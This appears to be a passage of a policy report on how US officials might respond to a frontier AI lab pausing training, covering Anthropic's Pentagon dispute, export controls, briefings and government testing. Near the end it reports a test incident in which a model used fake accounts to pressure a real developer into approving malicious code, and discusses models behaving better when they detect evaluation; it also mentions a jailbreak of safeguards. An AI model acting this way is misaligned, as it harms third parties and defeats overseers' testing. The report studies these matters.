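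BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order. That was more than a month past the Pentagon's own deadline, and nobody explained the delay, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

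Anthropic itself made the move easier. In March, Amodei (2026) promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government permitted. This spared soldiers a gap in service during a war, and it meant officials could punish Anthropic without giving up a working system.

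The quality of the replacements is less clear. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to be positive, since Michael was defending his own department's decision and Palantir needs the Pentagon's business. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official mostly blamed those systems, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models' quality.

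Officials also still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April, while a court challenge to the blacklist was pending, Amodei talked with senior White House officials about Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability. According to news reports from around that time, which Lin cites, NASA and the NSA were starting to use it. The NSA is part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Anthropic stayed in favor with part of the government because it had a new model that officials could not get elsewhere, and a lab that stops training gives up its chance to produce another one.

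The Anthropic case shows that officials may act before all four conditions for steering are met. They had a strong motive and believed they had the legal power, but they didn't wait for an adequate substitute or for switching to become easy. They acted while Claude was the only model on the classified cloud, then spent seven months building the alternative. The difficulty of switching let Anthropic keep serving the military under the old limits in the meantime, but it didn't change the decision.

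### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google joined as a subcontractor that year. When its role became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war and asking it to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had launched the project, and other defenders replied that better analysis could save American lives.

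On June 1, 2018, Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later, Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity.

The contract was small. Google told employees it was worth $9 million, but the figure in leaked internal emails was at least $15 million, with a forecast of growth to $250 million a year. In October 2018 Google also stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The Pentagon canceled that contract in 2021, so Google missed little by withdrawing.

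Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir took over a central role, and Amazon and Microsoft took on parts of the work. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal probably slowed the program a little at most, and Palantir built a large business in its place. The case supports the replaceability argument in a market where several firms could do the job, and it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one company's refusal will stop a government.

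Google faced a backlash over competitiveness, but officials mainly criticized the company and did not blacklist it. In March 2019 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Joseph Dunford, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Trump then accused the company of helping China's military and not America's. Later that month he met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and said that Pichai was totally committed to the US military.

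Google's return took longer. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and that July it received an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's. By May 2026, according to Fudan University, it was one of eight companies the Pentagon was bringing onto its classified networks. Google was therefore helping to replace a lab that had set a limit much like Google's earlier pledge.

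This barely counts as steering under the four conditions. Google chose to leave, so officials needed no legal power to remove it. Other companies could supply image recognition, and the Pentagon had nine months' notice. Some officials had a motive to go further and punish Google, but they had little to gain, because the Pentagon still wanted Google's technology and Google had never ruled out all military work. The difference from 2026 may be due as much to who was in charge as to what the two companies did.

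### Would officials treat a pausing lab the same way?

A pause in training would not take away anything officials already have, and according to the undisputed evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed Claude model. A lab could halt training and still accept every lawful use of its existing models, so the Pentagon's central complaint, that a supplier wanted a veto over operations, would not apply.

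The Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI in the same months support this view. Between OpenAI's summer pause and its September halt, the Pentagon was moving classified work off Claude and onto models from OpenAI and others, and Michael was praising ChatGPT to reporters. Officials were taking work away from a lab that had refused them while giving more to one that kept pausing. The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI's pauses were short and officials who had just expelled one leading lab would have found it awkward to turn against another.

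A long pause would be different, because Claude's design means the military can't get a better version without a newly trained model. Michael has already called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, and asked what would have happened if that model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". He was talking about ordinary competition, but a long pause would also make a model fall behind.

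His remedy was to install several models. This protects a lab that pauses, because an official who can turn to another model has less reason to be angry about the halt and no reason to invoke the Defense Production Act. But it also makes the lab easier to replace. The obstacles that took seven months to overcome in Claude's case are much lower now, because competitors are on the classified networks with their security approvals and users know how to work with them.

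The appeals court's reasoning is a more serious problem for a lab that pauses because it doubts it can control its models. Katsas and Rao suggested that an AI model's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company behind it, could justify treating the product as a risk. A lab that says it paused because its models may behave unpredictably would be supporting the first part of that argument. It could answer that the warning applies to its next model and not to those in service, but it would need to make that distinction clear from the first announcement. Anthropic warns in its petition, according to Law360's summary, that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A paused lab would be in that position if it refused officials' request to resume training.

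The risk to a lab that pauses also depends on which court understood the dispute better. If Lin was right that officials were punishing public criticism, a lab that pauses quietly, without criticizing the government's AI policy, has little to fear from them. If the refusal alone was enough to provoke them, tone matters less, and a lab should worry most about requests it would have to refuse.

Officials who lost patience with a paused lab could send more of each month's work to whichever model was ahead. They would probably not repeat what they did to Anthropic, which led to two lawsuits and a finding of illegal retaliation.

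## Would briefing security agencies first prevent a backlash?

A briefing would probably make a backlash less likely, but Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests it can't prevent one. Anthropic told senior officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, before announcing it in April. Within weeks the White House was looking for a way around the Pentagon's blacklist. But in June the Commerce Department forced two newer Anthropic models offline for 18 days, even though the US government had helped test the safeguards on one of them before its release.

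Anthropic kept training new models while it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and some agencies could use the withheld model. Officials might react less well to early warning of a training pause, because a pause would give them no new model.

### How a briefing would work

No federal rule requires a lab to warn the government before it stops training, so the lab would have to decide whom to tell, when and how. The closest thing to an official channel is the voluntary review under the June 2 executive order. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security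 Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access instead of 30, and some industry officials wanted 14.

The order deals with releases and doesn't mention pauses. A lab could still use the channel to brief officials about a pause, but they would mainly want to know what the model can do and when they can have it.

For a pause, the lab would need to reach technical staff at the NSA and CAISI, who can check the evidence, and the national cyber director and the president's senior staff, who can explain the decision to the president. It would also need to reach Commerce, which runs the export controls, and defense customers, who need to hear that the models they already use will keep working. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company dealt with a similar set of offices in the spring of 2026: the national cyber director,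 the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies.

The lab should bring the test results or incident logs behind its decision, a list of the work that will continue, and its conditions for resuming. A company's own findings are not normally classified, so the lab could present most of this in an ordinary meeting under a confidentiality agreement. It would need a secure room and staff with clearances to discuss intelligence about foreign attempts to steal model weights, or flaws in classified government systems. Mythos found such flaws during a test with intelligence agencies, according to Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026).

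After an accident, a lab should stop first and call officials the same day. For a planned pause, a few days' notice is probably enough for officials to ask questions and prepare a statement. More notice would help them study the evidence, but it would also leave more time for leaks and objections.

### Why tell officials early?

An official who first hears of a halt from a reporter has to respond without knowing the reasons, and the easiest response is to complain that China will benefit. With two days' notice, the same official can consult technical staff and agree with colleagues on what to say publicly. OpenAI benefited from this in August, after telling the White House about Astra's delay.

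A briefing can also win a lab allies inside government. NSA analysts who have seen the evidence can defend the decision to pause in meetings the lab can't attend, and other officials will trust them more than they would trust the lab's lobbyists. These allies matter most when the White House and the Pentagon disagree about a lab, as they did about Anthropic.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a simpler reason for the company's own briefings: "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026).

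### Mythos and Project Glasswing

An Anthropic official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that the company briefed senior officials across the government on what Mythos Preview could do in attack and defense before any outsider received the model. The briefings included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps protect services such as power and water.

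On April 7 Anthropic announced the model and said it had no plans to make it generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access so they can find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similar tools. It started with 11 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free use. By then the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

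Access within the government was uneven. Two weeks after the announcement, the NSA was using Mythos and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA had received only a briefing, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Treasury and the national cyber director were still negotiating access. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA didn't get the model until June, and that the national cyber director's office still hadn't set clear parameters for using it.

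The delay at CISA suggests that a briefing can achieve little even when it reaches the right agency. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon made matters worse by turning Mythos into what Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) calls a "hot potato" for Trump officials. If a lab already has bad relations with the administration, officials who understand its evidence may not want to be seen agreeing with it.

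### A thaw, with conditions

Still, relations with the White House improved quickly. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, met Amodei in mid-April, and both sides called the talk productive. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, told listeners to "take this seriously". By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation and use Mythos. One source in Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) called this a way to "save face and bring em back in."

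The Pentagon remained hostile to Anthropic even as the company's relations with other officials improved. On April 30, Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Probably little of the improvement came from the briefings. Axios wrote that agencies were "clamoring" for Mythos, and without the model the same meetings would have given the White House little reason to make peace.

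Officials also began to influence who else could have the model. In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reason was security, and another, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, was that Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint".

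The objection delayed the expansion but didn't stop it. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and its partners, Anthropic added about 150 organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The executive order Trump signed the same day invites developers to choose their early partners together with the government, so the White House's informal influence over that choice became part of official policy.

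### The export controls of June 2026

Around the same time, the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls for the first time, after learning that an organization in a foreign country could use Mythos. The White House said this organization had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing a threat.

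On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic's teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release.

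Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Amodei answered that the problem was limited and specific.

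At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

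The letter gave no details of the security concern. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* later connected the order to fears about China, but an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic apparently still didn't know all of the government's concerns after months of contact with it.

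Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't formally reviewed the decision and didn't have to. The legal basis was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, points out that someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers, never its weights, so it's doubtful that providing those answers "exports" the model.

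Anthropic argued that many weaker models could also find the flaws Fable found during Amazon's demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

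Anthropic also made new promises to give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

### Did early knowledge bring support or control?

Knowing what Mythos could do gave officials a reason to welcome Anthropic back, but also a reason to worry when someone reported a hole in the safeguards of its next model, Fable. If they had thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's abilities, they would hardly have cared about a jailbreak of Fable.

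The briefings had won Anthropic some allies, but the June dispute turned them against it. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," one administration official told Axios. "They screwed us." Officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order and had at first dismissed the jailbreak. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. Officials who vouch for a company risk their own reputations, and they will resent anything it does later that makes them look naive.

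Officials also had sources of evidence other than Anthropic. One phone call from Amazon, a partner in Glasswing and a major investor in Anthropic, outweighed weeks of government testing within about a day. A lab planning a pause should therefore assume that cloud providers, investors and rivals will give officials their own accounts of it, and should have someone who can answer a worried official the same evening.

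Anthropic's bad relations with the administration don't fully explain the controls, because officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, but only with protections against political favoritism, which the June letter did not include.

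The June dispute offers some encouragement to a lab that wants to pause. The officials involved wanted Anthropic to be more careful, and none of them complained that it was developing models too slowly. A lab that stops because it doubts its safeguards would be doing voluntarily what they had spent 24 hours asking for. Export controls also can't force anyone to train a model. But these officials were worried about hacking and were reacting to a product already on the market. Others in the government care more about staying ahead of China, and the dispute doesn't show how they would respond to a long pause.

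### What a briefing could cost

Briefing officials before a pause gives them a chance to ask the lab privately to keep going. If the lab then pauses anyway, it has refused their request, which is more serious than a disagreement after the announcement. The Pentagon dispute showed how badly a refusal can end. A lab can reduce this risk by presenting the pause as a decision it has already made and inviting only questions, but it should still work out beforehand how it would answer a request to continue.

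News of a planned pause could also leak. On March 29, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top officials about the model. The leak may not have come from the government, since the story cited both AI and government officials, and Fortune had separately obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post. The leak did little harm because it made people take the model seriously. A leak about a pause would be worse for the lab, because critics could describe the decision as weakness or panic before the lab had explained it.

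An official who learns that a lab has stopped work on a dangerous model may want that model. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking operations, told Nextgov/FCW that people in offensive cyber work would see "huge potential" in Mythos. Handing over a model is reasonable if the lab is mainly worried about criminals using it. If the lab stopped because it doubts that anyone can control the model, putting a copy on a government network could defeat the purpose of the pause. Officials might also try to compel the lab to continue, perhaps through the Defense Production Act, and they would know from the briefing what to ask for.

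Agencies may also respond differently to the same company, as the NSA and the rest of the Pentagon did to Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that agencies seek exceptions when they don't want to be bound by another agency's failed negotiation. That can help a lab, since one hostile department may not turn the others against it. But if the lab briefs only the agencies that like it, the White House may feel that the lab has gone behind its back. Briefing the White House on the same day as the security agencies avoids this, but means more people could leak the news.

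### Can a listed company tell officials before investors?

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay. The company announced its training delay 11 days later, so the news mattered to shareholders as well as officials. A long pause at a company like this would almost certainly be "material", meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important.

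US securities law doesn't generally stop a company from telling officials first. The main rule on selective disclosure is Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000. If a company gives material news to market professionals such as brokers and fund managers, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must also tell the public, at the same time if it shared the news on purpose and promptly if by accident. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to government officials.

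An official might own the company's shares, however. Regulation FD makes an exception for anyone who expressly agrees to keep the news confidential, so a lab should obtain that agreement before the meeting. Officials who learn of a pause this way can't lawfully trade on it. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress, their staff and federal employees.

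A company also doesn't have to announce every important decision immediately. The SEC requires companies to report specific events within four business days, and a delayed training run isn't on the list. Stock exchanges expect listed companies to release material news promptly but allow some delay for good reasons if the company can keep the news secret. If it leaks, the exchange may press for an immediate statement.

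The greater legal danger is in what the company says and does between the briefing and the announcement. If executives tell investors that training is on schedule while other staff tell the NSA that it will stop, shareholders could sue for fraud. Employees who know about the pause must not trade, and the company shouldn't buy back or sell its own shares. These constraints favor a short gap, ideally while the market is closed.

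Anthropic had prepared investors for this kind of news. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company filed its prospectus on October 26. In it, Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes that the company also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. Such warnings make it harder for buyers of the shares to complain later that nobody told them the company might slow down, but they don't cover a pause the company has already decided on. US courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a risk as something that might happen when it already had.

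## Would evidence from government testers persuade officials?

Evidence from government testers would probably persuade officials that a danger is real if testers know how to measure that kind of danger. In 2026 that mainly meant hacking. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and published the results, so officials who distrusted Anthropic could check its warning against the results. Testers are much less able to confirm that a lab is losing control of its models, though loss of control is a likelier reason than hacking to stop training. CAISI also became less useful as a public source of evidence during the year, because the White House told it to stop publishing reviews and then began managing it more closely.

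### Why officials discount a lab's warning

A lab that calls its model dangerous is also saying that the model is powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. The lab may also want regulation that a large company can afford and a start-up can't. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay on pacing that Anthropic's warnings have led critics to accuse it of hype and "regulatory capture", or bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A halt is harder to dismiss than a warning because it costs the lab money, but officials may still suspect that the lab had technical trouble and would have stopped anyway.

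Outsiders disagreed about how unusual Mythos was. In June more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They wanted the administration to lift its export controls on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks. So Anthropic's warning had a real basis, but officials couldn't have known that from Anthropic's word alone.

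### How much a tester's word could add

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far evidence should change someone's mind. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model's danger justifies a halt, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Labs have reasons to issue warnings whether or not the danger is serious, so the lab's word might multiply the odds by only 1.5. A government tester has less to gain, so its confirmation might multiply the odds by 6. If the tester looks for the danger and doesn't find it, that might multiply the odds by 0.4.

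| What the official learns | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab says the danger is serious | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| A government tester confirms it | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A government tester fails to find it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9% |

Each row starts from a probability of 20 percent. The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much officials trust either source. If the official hears the lab's warning and the tester then confirms it, the probability rises to 69 percent, as long as the tester did its own work and didn't just repeat the lab's. If the tester finds nothing after the lab's warning, the probability falls to 13 percent, below the starting 20 percent.

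A lab that asks for a test therefore risks weakening its case. A tester with ratios of 6 and 0.4 detects a real danger about 64 percent of the time and raises a false alarm about 11 percent of the time. A lab that is 90 percent sure of the danger should expect such a tester to confirm it only about 59 percent of the time. In the other 41 percent of cases, the official would end up less persuaded than if the lab had not asked.

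The example also leaves out whether a test result justifies a halt, which no test can determine. A tester can establish that a model is able to break into a company's network, but the case for halting depends on what else the lab could do about it and what rivals would do in the meantime. Agencies that accepted Anthropic's account of Mythos mostly responded by asking to use the model.

### What can CAISI and UK AISI do?

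CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its published evaluations carry the earlier name.

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in the spring of 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Testers sometimes get more access than paying customers do. For a comparison published in July, CAISI ran closed American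 models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also had no permanent director since the summer. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

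CAISI can stretch these resources by working with private companies. Under a research agreement, it asked Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, to start with chemistry. Scale produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could help either an ordinary chemist or someone making a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. A typical model got half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question had a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that labs can't train on them, which makes the scores more reliable but harder for outsiders to check.

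The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, not CAISI, develop the classified hacking tests for the voluntary review under the June 2 executive order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

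UK AISI sits inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It isn't a regulator either, and it also relies on labs for access, but it has more than 100 technical staff and regularly publishes its results. It is currently the better choice for a lab that wants to cite public evidence about an American model. Some American officials may give less weight to a foreign agency's findings, although CAISI was willing to publish jointly with UK AISI in July.

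### What they found about Mythos

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of hacking test that UK AISI gave the model. One kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

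The other kind, called a cyber range, is a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

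These numbers supported Anthropic's central claim, but the test had limits that matter to an official. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. A lab that invites testers in has to accept findings that ease fears as well as findings that support its claims. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, read this evaluation as confirming part of what Anthropic had said while disproving the most extreme fears.

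A tester's failure to find a danger can quickly go out of date. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Soon afterwards UK AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* An official who relied on the first result would have been wrong within weeks. The article also estimates that the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend.

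CAISI hasn't published an evaluation of Mythos. The most striking American finding became public through Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who told a hearing on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The agency declined to comment, AP reports. Without a description of the test, outsiders can't tell whether the model started inside those systems, how well they were defended or how much help it had. Warner used the result to argue that labs should have to submit models for evaluation before release, according to The Next Web (2026), so evidence that a lab hopes will make officials more patient may also lead them to regulate it.

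CAISI did publish assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that powers Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

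A lab planning a pause should want this kind of measurement as much as a test of its own model, because an official who fears losing ground to China needs to know how large the American lead is. Kimi K3's result was close to what Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved a few months earlier, so although the American lead in ability was large on this test, it amounted to only a few months. That makes a pause of a few weeks easier to defend and a pause of a year harder.

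### Can they test for misalignment?

Both agencies have mainly measured what a model can do when asked. But a lab that stops training because it doubts its control over a model needs evidence of misalignment, meaning things the model does that nobody asked for. The clearest government evidence of misalignment in 2026 came from a test designed for another purpose.

UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag challenge. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on public releases. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes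 one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

UK AISI's August 4 report was one of the two incidents that preceded Anthropic's unannounced pause that summer, so a government tester's findings can evidently contribute to a lab's decision to stop. It is unknown whether the findings would have persuaded American officials to accept the pause, because Anthropic told the public only after the pause had ended.

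In October UK AISI and Anthropic each published a closer study of the runs. Newer models had behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognizing that they were being evaluated. If models behave well because they know they are being tested, a clean result is very weak evidence that they are safe. In the worked example, the ratio for finding nothing would move from 0.4 toward 1. A careful official would then barely change their mind, though a less careful one would still be reassured.

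Timing is another obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior emerged only after a 24-hour internal alignment review, while Anthropic's own staff were using the model under monitoring. The review was too short to reproduce long tasks on a live network. Government testers, who usually receive a nearly finished model for a few weeks, face a version of the same problem. If a lab halts a training run halfway, there may be no finished model to test. The testers would then have to examine intermediate versions, training logs and the tasks the model was rewarded for, and they would need people who know how the lab's training works.

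### Evaluators inside the lab

Amodei's answer is to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. In September he committed the company to giving a team such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models handle long tasks, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment in "training pipelines and processes" as well as in finished models. Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

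A small episode from August suggests that this helps because preparing for outside review can improve the evidence before the review begins. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and had disclosed three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a batch the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the batch contained a fourth incident and that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

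METR can therefore see much of what CAISI can't, but officials may not trust it. Constantin reports that when Sacks told the labs to slow down without asking for favors, he also questioned METR's independence. Even someone who respects METR's work can understand his doubt. The lab invites the evaluators in and could stop cooperating with them, and people who choose to work on AI risk tend to share the worries of the lab's safety staff. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But unlike METR, those supervisors answer to the government and have legal powers over the companies they supervise.

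An official who shares Sacks's suspicion might give METR's confirmation a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise a 20 percent probability only to 33 percent. A lab could make a stronger case by having METR collect the evidence during training and then asking a government tester to reproduce the most important results. The official would then have to trust only the government's check of a specific finding, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, and not METR's judgment about risk.

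The Federation of American Scientists proposes involving federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, in the NSA's tests. These centers already work for the Defense Department in secure facilities, and their government agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal is for them to assess the standards for hacking ability, and investigating a lab's training would go beyond that. They would probably be more credible to defense officials than METR but less skilled at such investigations at first.

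### The H5N1 pause of 2012

Biologists have tried something close to this sequence, with a government panel examining the danger before researchers stopped. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

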